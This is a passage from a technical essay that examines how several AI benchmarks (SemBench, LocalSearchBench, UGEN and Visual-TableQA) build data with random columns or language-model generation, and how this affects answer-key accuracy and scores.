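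The database matters more for a third check, which compares summaries of the search results that the agent's code and the reference code store. In one sample conversation, the customer wants a gluten-free Livonian meal (the Livonians are a small people on the Baltic coast) for about $120 in the Summerlin area of Las Vegas. T1 has an average of 56 restaurants per city, so there may well be no match. If so, a search with the wrong price limit would also return nothing, and this check might count the two results as equal.

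### Random cities for real animals

*SemBench* (Lao, Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses random columns to connect data that people have labelled. It tests database systems that call a language model when a query needs judgement, such as whether a picture shows an elephant. The benchmark has 55 queries in five scenarios. A program computes the answer key by running each query with the labels from the source data in place of the model's judgements.

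Only two of the scenarios clearly contain random columns. In the wildlife scenario, the pictures come from camera traps in a Kenyan conservancy and the recordings from a separate collection of animal sounds. Lao and colleagues randomly assigned each picture and recording one of five cities and one of four camera stations. In the cars scenario, they invented each vehicle's year, mileage, fuel, transmission, country, number plate and number of previous owners. They also assigned damage to the cars at random, limiting which kinds could occur together, and used real complaints, engine recordings and photographs as the evidence.

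One wildlife query asks which cities have a picture or recording of an elephant, and another asks where zebras and impalas both occur. Their answers depend on the random cities. A query that only counts elephant pictures does not depend on the random columns. In the cars scenario, a query that combines a photograph and a recording of the same car depends on which evidence the script assigned to that car.

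Suppose there are ten pictures of elephants and no recordings, and a system recognises eight of the pictures without any false alarms. It finds every city with an elephant if each missed picture comes from a city where it recognised another elephant picture. When the pictures are randomly assigned to five equally likely cities, this happens 71% of the time. In the other 29% of assignments, the list of cities is incomplete, even though the system recognised the same eight pictures.

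Larger datasets reduce this luck, but the randomly generated locations then make the answer predictable. With 30 pictures of a species, the chance that all five cities have at least one is over 99%, so a system could answer "all five" without looking at a picture. Lao and colleagues found that scores on the zebra query rose slightly with more data, which they attribute to each city offering more chances to recognise an animal. Their explanation is probably right, but the answer also becomes easier to guess. Real animals are tied to their habitats, so real locations would probably leave some cities without zebras however many pictures there were.

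As in BOULDER, giving every system the same random cities does not guarantee a neutral comparison. ThalamusDB, an academic system, stops examining a city's records once it has found an elephant there. On the elephant query it cost about $0.01, against $0.12 for Google's BigQuery and $0.13 for Palimpzest, another academic system, and all three scored 0.75. Random assignment spreads the elephants evenly across the cities, which favours early stopping. If elephants lived near only two of the cities, ThalamusDB would have to examine every record from the other three, unless it mistook another animal for an elephant. It would probably still be cheaper, though by less.

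### What rules repair

Rules are good at excluding impossible records. BOULDER's restaurants cannot close before they open, and T1's customers never check out of a hotel before they check in. But each rule applies only to certain fields. In SemBench, older cars and those with higher mileage tend to have had more owners, but Lao and colleagues mention no link between mileage and year, or between fuel and transmission. If the script draws these independently, a new car can have very high mileage, and an electric car can have a manual gearbox. T1's hotels have fields for beach access, ocean views and ski lodging, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not say that these depend on the city. If they do not, a hotel in inland St. Louis could have an ocean view.

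More rules could fix these cases. Unrealistic frequencies are harder to fix, because a rule about which values are allowed does not determine how common each one should be. The makers would need real counts to draw from to give busy routes more flights or put zebras in the right places. Realistic frequencies would add little to T1, which mainly tests whether an agent passes the right parameters to a tool, but they would matter much more in a test of whether an agent can find good fares.

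Rules about single records also do not prevent ties between records. T1's hotel ratings run from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, which gives 41 possible values for an average of 148 hotels per city. If all ratings were equally likely, two or more hotels would share the top rating in about 90% of cities of that size. Linking ratings to amenities changes this figure but is unlikely to eliminate ties. Ties do little harm in T1, which compares code and search results, but they would matter if an answer key named a single "best-rated hotel".

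Preventing such ties requires a rule about the question. BOULDER has one for questions about ticket prices. Its script chooses the customer's departure window so that exactly one train fits.

Even when the records are consistent, the rule for computing the answer can be disputed. In one BOULDER problem, 12 trains leave between 20:00 and midnight, at 7, 21 and 37 minutes past each hour. Command A was asked how often they run on average. It divided 240 minutes by 12 trains and answered 20 minutes. The answer key is 19 minutes, which matches the 210 minutes between the first train at 20:07 and the last at 23:37 divided by the 11 gaps between trains. Both readings of the question are reasonable, but the model's answer scores only 0.83. Both methods would have given 30 minutes without the trains at 21 minutes past, which were probably the second operator's.

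## LocalSearchBench: missing business details written by a language model

A language model can fill almost any gap in a record, including a café's facilities or a noodle shop's opening hours, while a script can invent only the fields its author has written rules for. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used a model to fill gaps on a very large scale. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese company whose app people use to order meals, book hotels and find local shops.

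LocalSearchBench, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, tests agents that search for local services. It has 1,354,185 business profiles from nine Chinese cities and 900 questions, 100 for each city. Each question takes three to five steps to answer and may ask for several businesses that fit together, such as a restaurant, a shop and a hotel for the same outing. The agent can search the profiles and the web. An earlier version had 150,031 profiles from three cities and 300 questions.

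### From 12 fields to 29

The profiles began as real records from Meituan's search results. Each had 12 basic fields, and many values were missing or in inconsistent formats. He and colleagues considered these records too sparse for agents that must compare businesses in detail, so they had a language model expand each one to 29 fields, 17 of them new. To disguise the businesses, a second model then rewrote six fields (the name, description, address, landline number, mobile number and email) and left the rest unchanged.

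The published prompt required the first model to keep the platform's address, rating and number of reviews wherever these existed. The table lists fields that the model had to write itself, or could write when the platform had no value.

| Field | Instruction to the model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A reasonable weekly schedule | Fact |
| Facilities | 5 to 10 items, such as free Wi-Fi | Fact |
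| Promotions | Up to three | Fact |
| Delivery range | Between 1 and 25 km | Fact |
| Price range and average price | Within the prices of the listed products | Fact |
| Landmark | One near the business | Fact |
| Latitude and longitude | Infer from the city, district and business area | Fact |
| Rating and number of reviews | Keep the original; otherwise 1 to 5, and at most 10,000 reviews | Fact |
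| Phone numbers and email | Valid format | Fact, but rewritten in the disguise |
| Description | Under 50 characters, matching the name and type | Description |
| Tags | 5 to 8 that suit the type of business | Description |

Most of these fields state facts that a customer might act on. The price fields are better grounded than the others because they must fit the product prices. But the model also writes a price for every product, and where the platform gave none, the model is only instructed to keep prices at a reasonable market level.

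The coordinates are far more precise than the information behind them. The prompt requires six decimal places, which specify latitude to about 11 centimetres, but the model bases the coordinates on a business area that may cover many streets.

The prompt also gives the model no option to mark a field as unknown. It instructs the model to enrich every field, and completeness counts for a fifth of the quality score. Leaving a closing time blank would therefore have scored worse than guessing one, even though it would have been more honest.

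### What the model judge could check

To validate the data, He and colleagues drew 1,000 profiles at random and had Claude Sonnet 4 compare each expanded profile with the original record. The model scored each field 1 or 0 against written criteria. The scores fall under six weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | 20% | 0.8605 | All |
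| Logical consistency | 30% | 0.9000 | Name, category, price range, opening hours, facilities |
| Geographic accuracy | 10% | 0.8568 | City, district, landmark, address |
| Content quality | 20% | 0.8521 | Description, rating, reviews, tags, promotions, products |
| Format standardisation | 10% | 0.9060 | Phone numbers, email |
| "Innovation Degree" | 10% | 0.7080 | Name |

The weighted total is 0.8596. It includes "Innovation Degree", which measures how original and varied the business names are, but it does not count whether the new fields are true.

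The judge can catch a changed district or rating by comparing it with the original record, but it has nothing to compare a new field with. The criteria accept opening hours if the format is reasonable and the schedule suits the type of business. If a noodle shop is really open from 6:00 to 14:00 and the model writes 10:00 to 22:00, the profile passes. Even under "geographic accuracy", a landmark only needs to be reasonable and match the business area.

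A pass is evidence of truth only if true values pass more often than false ones. Suppose 40% of the opening hours the model wrote are true, 98% of the true ones pass, and 90% of the false ones pass because they look normal. The judge would then approve 93% of the hours, and the share that are true would rise only from 40% before the check to 42% among those approved.

Some criteria would reject true values. A lunch box over 80 yuan or a bubble tea over 60 yuan counts as unreasonable, though an expensive shop may charge that much. Many of the other criteria repeat the instructions given to the first model, such as the limit of 10,000 reviews and the number of digits in a phone number. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the model followed its instructions.

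He and colleagues also asked four people who know the local-services business to rate the data. Across 20 fields, they agreed with the model judge 86.51% of the time, with agreement of about 96% for opening hours and price range and 63% for descriptions. But they rated consistency, completeness and anonymisation, so their agreement on opening hours shows only that they and the model found the same schedules plausible.

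The other evidence of quality is that the expanded profiles improved retrieval by 16.5% on queries from the benchmark's own question-building process. The search tool turns each profile into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 profiles closest to the query. A second model ranks these and passes the best 20 to the agent. A profile that mentions private dining rooms is easier to find with a query about private rooms, whether or not the restaurant has any.

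If someone shuffled the lists of facilities among the restaurants, the expanded profiles would probably still score higher than the bare records, provided the test judged relevance from the profiles themselves. A database of 12-field records could not support many of the questions, and the gain is good evidence that the new fields make the database searchable, but it is not evidence that the fields are true.

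### How often models write true tables from memory

Only a comparison with the real businesses could show how many of the new values are true. The closest substitute is research on how well language models fill in tables of public facts from memory.

*Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues, 2025), an early test, gave eight models the descriptions and column headings of 100 Wikipedia tables and asked them to generate the tables. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, reached an F1 score of 25.4%, which combines the share of its cells that were right with the share of the true cells it produced.

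Berkovitch and colleagues also tested a task closer to Meituan's, in which the subject of each record is known but its details are missing. They gave the models the cells that identify each row, such as the year and name of an athletics competition, and asked for the rest. The best score on the remaining cells was 30.9%. In the main test, scores tended to fall as the share of columns with numbers or dates rose, and they were lower for tables from less-visited pages. The details of a neighbourhood restaurant would presumably be even harder to get right, since models train on Wikipedia but may never have seen a page about the restaurant.

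*RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 696 questions whose answers were tables with an average of 27 rows and five columns. No model exceeded 25% accuracy. Some of the errors concerned facts the model knew. One model gave the area of Maricopa County, Arizona, as 8,500 square miles in a table of US counties, but gave the correct figure of 9,224 when asked about that county alone.

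The number of columns was part of the cause. As Satriani and colleagues raised the number of attributes requested at once from one to fifty, accuracy on a given attribute fell in a straight line from 100% to 20%. At that rate, a model asked for 17 attributes would be right about 74% of the time on a fact it always gets right when asked for it alone. This is only a rough guide to LocalSearchBench because the data and models were different, but Meituan's prompt also asks for a whole profile in one reply. Satriani and colleagues left prices and user reviews out of their human-written questions because such values change or are subjective. Meituan's model had to supply prices, as well as ratings where the platform had none.

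A newer benchmark, *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), tests local knowledge directly by asking 13 models about US counties. The best model scored 56.8% on narrative questions, but none reached 15.5% on numerical ones. Web access improved the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% but reduced that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%.

The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better on all three tests. But no model can recall opening hours that were missing from its training data, so it has to guess them for small businesses.

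Guessing works better for some fields than these scores suggest. If most restaurants in a city open from 10:00 to 22:00, a model that writes those hours everywhere will usually be right, but businesses with unusual hours will disappear from the data. An agent could then answer many questions about opening hours without reading a profile, which would be an artefact of the generator. Counting how often each schedule occurs in the database would show whether this happened.

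### Why false details may do little harm

The second model changes each shop's name and building number, which weakens the objection that the details are false. The profile no longer describes a real shop, so there are no real opening hours for it to contradict. The new names also avoid the conflict that TravelPlanner creates for the agent by attaching invented facts to real places. Grading is closed-world, and the agent can look up every value in the profiles.

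He and colleagues also put most of their human effort into the questions and answers, which affect the grade more directly than a typical profile does. They started from 1,200 simple questions, 90% of them from Meituan's platform. For each city, they used public sources to list landmarks, events, local dishes and typical prices, and annotators from the area checked the lists. Annotators from the platform then wrote the multi-step questions and recorded what the agent must find at each step and which tool it must use.

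The search tool retrieved profiles for each question, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 drafted an answer with help from experts. The team instructed the models to cite details from the profiles and add nothing else. Three of the paper's authors then reviewed each answer independently, and the team dropped questions that were unclear or could not be answered from the data.

These precautions support a claim about searching and combining records, but they give less support to calling the benchmark "real-world". The mix of business types and many of the questions come from the platform, but the relations between a restaurant's price, hours and facilities partly reflect the combinations a language model tends to generate.

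The web search tool can also return real restaurants that are not in the disguised database. It uses Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and is meant for weather, events and general knowledge. In the earlier version, web search raised average correctness from 25.58% to 29.95% but lowered faithfulness, a rating of how well an answer avoids made-up content, from 65.63% to 61.99%. LocalSearchBench attributes the drop in faithfulness to noise in the web results. Part of that noise may be real businesses that look made-up to a judge who has only the reference answer.

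For runs without tools, LocalSearchBench graded answers against the real platform's data, presumably because a model working from memory could name only real businesses. This was sensible, but it means scores with and without tools are based on different ground truth.

### How a written landmark can decide an answer

The project's website lists sample searches, including one for restaurants near the Bund, Shanghai's historic waterfront. A landmark written by a language model could determine which restaurants such a search finds. For example, a restaurant's original record might give its business area as East Nanjing Road, a shopping street that runs from the Bund to People's Square, and name no landmark.

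1. The first model has to add a nearby landmark. The Bund and People's Square are both plausible, and it writes "the Bund".
2. The judge would accept either, since both fit the business area.
3. The second model changes the restaurant's name and building number but keeps the landmark.
4. The search tool compares the profile with a query about restaurants near the Bund. The matching landmark moves the restaurant up the ranking and into the top 20.
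5. If the search is one step of a benchmark question, the models that draft the reference answer now see the restaurant and can include it.

If the first model had written "People's Square", the restaurant might have missed the top 20 and been left out of the answer key. The search tool also considers geographical proximity, but if it uses the profile's coordinates, the same model guessed those from the same business area, so they are not an independent check on the landmark.

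Questions with more conditions depend on more invented fields. If a question asks for dinner after a show that ends at 22:00, closing times determine which restaurants qualify. The result is arbitrary but fair, because the agent can read both fields.

Grading against the reference answer is less fair when another restaurant meets every condition but was not among the 20 retrieved for that answer. Each city has about 150,000 profiles, so this could easily happen with a loosely worded question. An agent that phrases its search differently may find that restaurant, and the judge may reject it because the reference answer names another. The human reviewers probably removed many ambiguous questions, but to rule out every alternative they would have had to search the whole city's data, including the facilities and opening hours that the first model invented.

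### What could lie behind the 580 failures

The best system in the KDD paper, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 35.60% of the questions correctly. The leaderboard on the project's website lists it at 32.93%, which is 24 fewer correct answers. He et al. analysed the 580 failures behind the 35.60% score, but none of their categories covers errors in the data or the answer key, so the analysis cannot show how many failures such errors caused.

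Some failures clearly did not come from the profiles or the answer key. On the leaderboard, the score of one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 21.18% to 30.24% when it reasoned before answering, though the profiles and key were the same. False details also cannot explain many failures, because an agent that copies a false closing time from the database agrees with the key.

The best models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Google and OpenAI all scored between 31.6% and 33%. In the earlier version of the benchmark, allowing more than five rounds of search did not raise the score of DeepSeek-V3.1, then the best model. Faulty answer keys could produce these plateaus, but so could a weak search tool or questions that were too hard for the models of 2025. If the models failed on the same questions, those would be the first to check.

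The leaderboard also rates DeepSeek-V3.2's answers at 77.63% for completeness, so most of its answers addressed much of the question but still did not match the reference. This could be because agents often chose other businesses that also fit, or because they made ordinary mistakes in long answers.

The judge's scores allow a rough estimate of how many questions involve flawed profiles. About 10% of the checks for logical consistency failed. If an answer depends on one checked field from each of three businesses, and the faults are independent, 27% of questions involve at least one faulty field. With five businesses, the share is 41%. Far fewer answers should be wrong, because most faults would not affect the choice of business and the reviewers had a chance to notice the rest.

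An audit could replace this guess with a measurement. Experts who had not seen the reference answers could solve a random sample of the failed questions, with unlimited access to the database. If they found the reference answer wrong or too narrow in 10% of the sample, about 58 of the 580 failures would be doubtful. Counting all 58 as correct would raise the agent's score to only 42%.

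## UGEN: whole tables and their labels written by a language model

A language model wrote every table in UGEN, and the answer key records what the makers asked it to write, so the key is wrong wherever the model wrote something else. A language model also wrote details of the businesses in LocalSearchBench, but people reviewed that benchmark's answers.

UGEN tests table union search, the task of finding tables whose rows could sensibly be added to a given table. Companies and governments often keep thousands of tables in a "data lake", a store of files with no common design. An analyst with a short table of buildings might search the lake for tables that list more buildings. The example below, from *ALT-GEN* (Pal, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2024), shows four columns of each table.

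| Table | Columns | Sample row |
|---|---|---|
| Given table | Building description, style, build year, designer | Guggenheim Museum Bilbao, Deconstructivism, 1997, Frank Gehry |
| Unionable | Building type, architectural style, year built, architect | Petronas Twin Towers, Postmodern, 1992–1998, César Pelli |
| Not unionable | Architectural theories, building use, architectural details, preservation status | Baroque, Worship, Ornate decorations, Protected monument |

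The second table's columns have different names from the first table's but the same meanings, so its rows fit in the first table. The third table is also about architecture, but its rows describe styles instead of buildings.

### The label as an instruction

UGEN has two versions. Pal, Khatiwada and colleagues (2023) created UGEN-V1 in *Generative Benchmark Creation for Table Union Search* by prompting GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write two tables at once. The prompt set the topic and the number of rows, columns and words. For a unionable pair, it also required the tables to share a certain number of columns with the same meaning and at least one related row value. For the other pairs, it included the sentence "They cannot be unioned because they have 0 semantically common columns."

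The benchmark covers 50 topics, from world geography to veterinary medicine. Each topic has one query table, ten tables labelled unionable with it and ten labelled non-unionable, which makes 1,000 labelled pairs in total. The tables have about eight rows each. Generating the whole set took about 10 hours and $18.

GPT-3 did not always do the task correctly. In one pair labelled unionable, both tables begin with the same galaxies and constellations and then give different details about them. Pal and colleagues note that this pair is better suited to a join, which adds columns to existing rows, than to a union, which adds rows.

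UGEN-V2 has the same number of topics and pairs, but Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, wrote it in stages. The model first wrote the column names for the query table and a unionable partner, then the names for a non-unionable table. Another prompt told it to check each result against the request and correct it if necessary. The model then wrote the rows about ten at a time, because it can produce only a limited amount of text in one reply. The prompt for the rows gave the topic and the column names but not the label, so V2's label reflects only the instruction given for the column names.

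### Why the makers used a model

The older benchmarks, TUS and SANTOS, consist of real tables cut into pieces. Two pieces of the same table count as unionable, and any other pair counts as non-unionable. The benchmark makers chose source tables on very different topics to make this labelling plausible, so a search method can do well by recognising the topic, without checking whether the rows fit together.

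A language model can write non-unionable tables on the same topic, which are harder to reject. The makers can also choose the topics and the length of the text. A script produces versions of each table with 0% to 20% of the values removed at random. Pal and colleagues found that removing 15% of V2's values halved the score of D3L, which compares columns one by one, but hardly affected methods that consider the whole table.

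The tables in UGEN need to be realistic but not necessarily true. This is reasonable because whether two tables fit together depends on what their columns mean. For example, a table of buildings is still about buildings if it names the wrong architect for one of them.

The main measure is mean average precision. A search method returns a ranked list of ten tables. The score for that query is the average of ten shares: the share of correct tables in the first one, the first two, and so on up to all ten. The score is 0.82 if the first five tables are correct and the last five wrong, and 0.18 if the order is reversed. Plain precision is 0.50 in both cases.

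The best method, Starmie, learns to represent each column in the context of its whole table. It scored 0.94 on TUS-Small and 0.95 on SANTOS-Small, but only 0.61 on V1 and 0.71 on V2. Its plain precision on V2 was 0.56, so almost half of the tables it returned were wrong according to the answer key. Pal and colleagues conclude that UGEN is harder than the older benchmarks.

### The makers' check of their labels

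Wrong labels would also lower the scores, so Pal and colleagues checked both versions by hand.

| Labels found correct | UGEN-V1 | UGEN-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unionable pairs | 90% | 98% |
| Non-unionable pairs | 64% | 96% |
| All pairs | 77% | 97% |

They present V2's verification step as a remedy for hallucination, by which they mean a model's failure to follow its prompt. The improvement is large, but V2 also used a different model, different prompts and a staged process. Without a version that differs only in the verification step, we cannot tell how much that step contributed.

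They also checked 100 pairs from TUS-Small that its makers had assumed were non-unionable, and found only 62% of those labels correct. So TUS-Small, which is made from real tables, had about as many errors among its non-unionable pairs as V1, yet Starmie scored 0.94 on it. Wrong labels lower a score only if they affect tables that a search method ranks near the top. In TUS-Small, pieces of the same source table probably fill the top places, with the mislabelled pairs further down. In UGEN, the mislabelled tables share the query's topic and compete with the correct ones for the top places.

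### Simple methods against specialised ones

In *Something's Fishy In The Data Lake*, Boutaleb, Amann and colleagues (2025) audited UGEN and four families of benchmarks made from real tables. They first tested whether simple methods could match the specialised ones.

The simplest methods count words. They sample up to 1,000 different values from each column, turn the words into a list of numbers and look for tables with similar lists, without any information about what the words mean. The other simple methods use SBERT, a general model that represents the meaning of text as numbers, without any training on table search. One version uses the column names and values, another only the names, and a third only the values.

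The table gives the precision of several methods over the first 10 results, or the first 20 for LakeBench WebTable, a collection of web tables that people labelled.

| Method | SANTOS | PYLON | UGEN-V1 | UGEN-V2 | LakeBench WebTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| SBERT, names and values | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| SBERT, names only | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
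| SBERT, values only | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Starmie | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| HEARTS | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Highest possible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

SBERT beat or matched the specialised methods on every benchmark in the table, including HEARTS, which comes from Boutaleb and colleagues themselves.

The UGEN scores look even weaker when compared with random guessing within the right topic. Half of the 20 tables on each topic are labeled "unionable", so a method that always found the right topic and then chose at random would have a precision of 0.50. Word counting has exactly this precision on V2, and no method in the table beats it by more than 11 points on V1.

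V1's prompt may also have raised the scores of word-counting methods. It called for related row values only in unionable pairs, so shared words are an artefact of generation that can reveal the label. On V2, whose prompts did not call for shared values, the word-counting score fell from 0.58 to 0.50 while SBERT's rose.

On V2, SBERT scored 0.65 from the column names alone and 0.68 with the values as well. The gap is small because the label was applied to the column names before the rows were generated. Column names are legitimate evidence, and an analyst would look at them first, but V2 is a weak test of how well a method interprets the contents of a table.

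### How the audit judged the labels

To find suspicious labels, Boutaleb and colleagues compared the key with SBERT's rankings. They counted highly ranked tables that weren't labelled "unionable", which might be matches the key had missed, and tables labelled "unionable" that SBERT did not return, which might be false matches. On V1, 16% of SBERT's first-ranked tables and 31% of its top five lacked the label. On V2, the figures were 6% and 16%.

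The two counts are always equal for UGEN, so the second adds no evidence. They are equal because each query has ten labelled tables, so any unlabelled table in the first five results takes a place that a labelled table could have filled. A disagreement may also be SBERT's mistake, and Boutaleb and colleagues use the counts only to select pairs for closer inspection.

Boutaleb and colleagues then gave pairs of UGEN tables to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model from early 2025. They asked it whether both tables describe the same kind of thing and whether enough of their important columns match. The prompt included examples from UGEN but left out the table names, which would have revealed the topic. Gemini judged each pair five times. The researchers checked 20 of its outputs by hand and report strong agreement, but give no figure.

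On V1, Gemini disagreed with the label for about 59% of the pairs it judged. Pairs labelled non-unionable that Gemini called unionable made up 34% of the total, and the reverse made up about 25%. The second figure is approximate because the published table uses the same description for 24.8% and 25.2%, and one of them must be the share that both the label and Gemini called unionable.

On V2, Gemini called 23.6% of the pairs unionable although they were labelled non-unionable. The table shows 0% for all pairs labelled unionable, although these make up half of the benchmark, so the V2 figures seem to cover only the pairs labelled non-unionable.

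Some labels are plainly wrong. Two V1 tables on archaeology are labelled "non-unionable" even though they have the same columns in a different order. Two V2 tables of veterinary cases have the same label, though both list the animal's type, breed, age, symptoms and diagnosis. Their file names give the topics as Veterinary Science and Veterinary Medicine, so the label may come from the makers' assumption that tables on different topics can never be unioned, rather than from an instruction to the model.

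### Faults in benchmarks made from real tables

Benchmarks made from real tables had other faults. In benchmarks made by cutting up larger tables, more than 90% of unionable pairs share at least half of their exact column names, which explains why word counting scores 0.99 on SANTOS. PYLON avoids this overlap by selecting separate tables from a public collection. But its topics are common, so a general model such as SBERT was already trained on their vocabulary and does better than Starmie.

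LakeBench's main fault is missing labels. For example, its answer key omits a pair of baseball tables that both hold player season statistics and share columns such as team, position, games and home runs. Grading treats an omitted pair as non-unionable, so a search method that finds it loses credit. Boutaleb and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen cases in which SBERT ranked a table second or third and the key did not list it, and found that the tables were unionable in 19 of them. This shows that many of SBERT's apparent errors on LakeBench were correct answers, but the sample contains only disagreements, so the 95% rate does not apply to LakeBench's labels as a whole.

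People labelled LakeBench, and its answer key also contains errors, but for a different reason. Human labellers cannot compare every table with every other, so they will miss some matches. UGEN's makers know which pairs they asked the model to write, but not whether it wrote them as asked.

### A hard task or wrong labels?

Based on the makers' and the auditors' error rates, a perfect search system would score an estimated 71% precision on UGEN V1. Each query has ten tables labelled unionable, and the makers' check found that nine of them really are. Of the ten labelled non-unionable, the auditors found that 3.6 on average are unionable too. A perfect system would therefore find 12.6 unionable tables and return ten of them, without knowing which ones are labelled unionable. About 9/12.6 of the tables it returned would be counted as correct.

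| Precision | UGEN-V1 | UGEN-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right topic, then a random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Best result in the audit | 61% | 68% |
| Perfect system, using the makers' error rates | 71% | 96% |
| Perfect system, using Gemini's error rates | 43% | 81% |

The last row assumes that Gemini's rates apply to the whole benchmark and that all of V2's unionable labels are correct. For V1, the result is absurd. Every method in the audit scored at least 56%, so even a method that counts words would score higher than one that knew the correct labels.

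The most likely explanation is that Gemini judged mostly disputed pairs. The audit's main text suggests that Gemini judged every pair, but according to the appendix, the process targeted pairs whose labels disagreed with the search results. Wrong labels are much more common among such pairs than in the benchmark as a whole, so the makers' 23% is a better estimate of V1's overall error rate than the 59%, although they were checking their own work.

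Even by the makers' figures, wrong labels explain much of the low scores on V1. Because of those labels, a perfect system would score 29 points below full marks, and the best method scores only 10 points below that. On V2, the best method scores 13 to 28 points below what a perfect system would, so the task does seem to be hard for these methods. This supports the makers' claim about V2, but not their use of V1's low scores as evidence of difficulty.

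### Can one model judge another's tables?

A model judge has a better basis for its decisions here than in LocalSearchBench, where it had to assess opening hours without access to the real ones, because the tables contain everything needed to decide whether they fit together. Gemini also comes from a different company than GPT-3 and Mixtral, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes. When it does make the same mistake, it will accept the wrong label, and the audit will undercount errors.

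The five repeated judgements add little, because a model can make the same mistake five times. The hand check covered only 20 outputs. Even if all 20 had been correct, an error rate of up to 14% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

A bigger problem is that Gemini and the makers used different definitions. Pal and colleagues note that current methods count tables as unionable if they share a single column with the same meaning. The audit's prompt requires several important columns to match and both tables to describe the same kind of thing. A V1 pair that shares 4 of 14 columns could therefore be correctly labeled unionable under the makers' definition and non-unionable under the audit's.

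The difference in strictness affects only one direction of disagreement. If a pair labelled non-unionable passes Gemini's stricter test, it should also pass the makers' looser one, so either the label is wrong or Gemini misread the tables. The 34% on V1 and 23.6% on V2 are therefore better evidence of faulty labels than the 25% in the other direction. The makers' own check also found more errors among V1's non-unionable pairs than among its unionable ones.

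People disagree about these tables too. In *Human-Centered Exploration of Table Unionability*, Klimenkova, Marimuthu and Shraga (2026) asked 58 students in data science and related fields to judge 26 pairs from UGEN. Individual judgements matched the labels 61.2% of the time, and majority votes matched them 75.2%. Fifteen people split eight to seven on one pair. Both tables gave continents and languages, but one listed countries and the other cities. Some participants thought the columns were similar enough, while others objected that the tables described different things or that the column names did not match.

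Klimenkova and colleagues treat UGEN's labels as correct and describe the participants as overconfident because their average confidence was above 70%. If some of the labels are wrong, some of those confident answers were right. In an earlier study by the same group, language models working alone matched the labels 59.4% of the time, about as often as a single person. These figures measure only agreement with UGEN's labels, so they can't be used to determine who is right. A stronger judge from late 2026 would probably misread fewer tables, but it would still need a definition of "unionable" to label the pair the students disagreed on.

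### Why rows written word by word can contradict themselves

When a model writes a table, the values can be wrong as well as the labels. One of V1's published examples includes this row about space missions: Soviet Union, 1966, 8 days 20 hours, Earth–Moon, CSM, Apollo 11. Apollo 11 was an American mission launched in 1969, although each value is plausible in its column and the CSM was Apollo's command and service module.

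Xu, Lee and colleagues, in *Why LLMs Are Bad at Synthetic Table Generation*, explain how such errors can arise. A language model writes a row from left to right and chooses each value on the basis of what it has already written. For a row with values *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the probability of the whole row is

P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ₋₁).

This formula is exact for any order of columns, but some orders are much harder for a model to learn. In a table of space missions, the spacecraft determines the country and the launch date (a functional dependency). If the spacecraft comes first, the model only has to recall two facts about it. In V1's table, the country and date came first and the spacecraft last. The model probably started describing a Soviet mission of 1966. It then wrote "Earth–Moon" and "CSM", which made Apollo 11 a likely ending, and it could not go back and change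 the country.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of column order on a table of US locations with a state, a latitude and a longitude. The coordinates determine the state, so a row is false if its point lies outside the state it lists. GReaT, which trains a small language model on rows with their columns in random order, produced false rows 8.2% of the time. When they trained the same model with the state always first, the rate fell to 2.9%. The rate also depended on the state's shape. With random column order, it was 22.3% for West Virginia, which has irregular borders, and only 0.5% for rectangular Colorado. Putting the state first reduced West Virginia's rate to 3.4%.

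Ordinary quality checks can miss these errors. A classifier trained to tell GReaT's locations from real ones was right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though one row in twelve had a place in the wrong state.

Writing from left to right does not fully explain these errors. Two generators that do not write word by word also broke the location rule, TabSyn in 21.5% of rows and CTGAN in 99.2%. The experiments also used a small model, DistilGPT2. Xu and colleagues argue that the problem persists in newer models, but they cite the cost of training large models and earlier reports about GPT-4 and did not test this themselves. A model that can plan a row before writing it, or revise it afterwards, should make fewer such errors.

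A row that lists Apollo 11 as a Soviet mission doesn't make UGEN's labels wrong, because the table is still about space missions. But it could harm a search method that uses relations between columns. The SANTOS method, which shares its name with the benchmark, recognises these relations using a database of known facts, so it can recognise fewer of them when rows are false. Its mean average precision fell from 0.94 on SANTOS-Small to 0.43 on V2. But D3L, which ignores relations between columns, also fell, from 0.52 to 0.15, so contradictory rows are unlikely to be the main cause. Correcting the rows while keeping the column names and labels would show how much the false rows affect the results.

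## Visual-TableQA: tables a language model makes from an image

UGEN's tables began with a written instruction. Other benchmarks start with a picture of a table or chart, which a model turns into data by one of two operations.

When a model transcribes a table from an image, any cells it misreads become errors in the answer key. A model that invents a table instead uses the image only as a guide to layout. It writes a new table, and a program draws a new image from that table, so no misread cell can enter the key. Errors can still enter through the questions and answers, which a model usually writes too.

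Lompo and Haraoui (2025), in *Visual-TableQA*, generated about 2,500 images of invented tables and 6,000 questions about them for under $100. The benchmark tests whether models that accept images can reason about tables with merged cells, colours and small diagrams.

### From 20 pictures to 2,500 tables

Only 20 pictures went into the process. Lompo and Haraoui chose them after searching scientific journals, financial reports, online newspapers and galleries of table designs. OpenAI's o3 converted each one into LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a table is a page or so of code, and GPT-4o listed 5,000 topics. The rest of the process ran as follows:

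1. One of 13 models, chosen at random, received a LaTeX table and three topics. It wrote three new tables that borrowed from the layout but changed it substantially.
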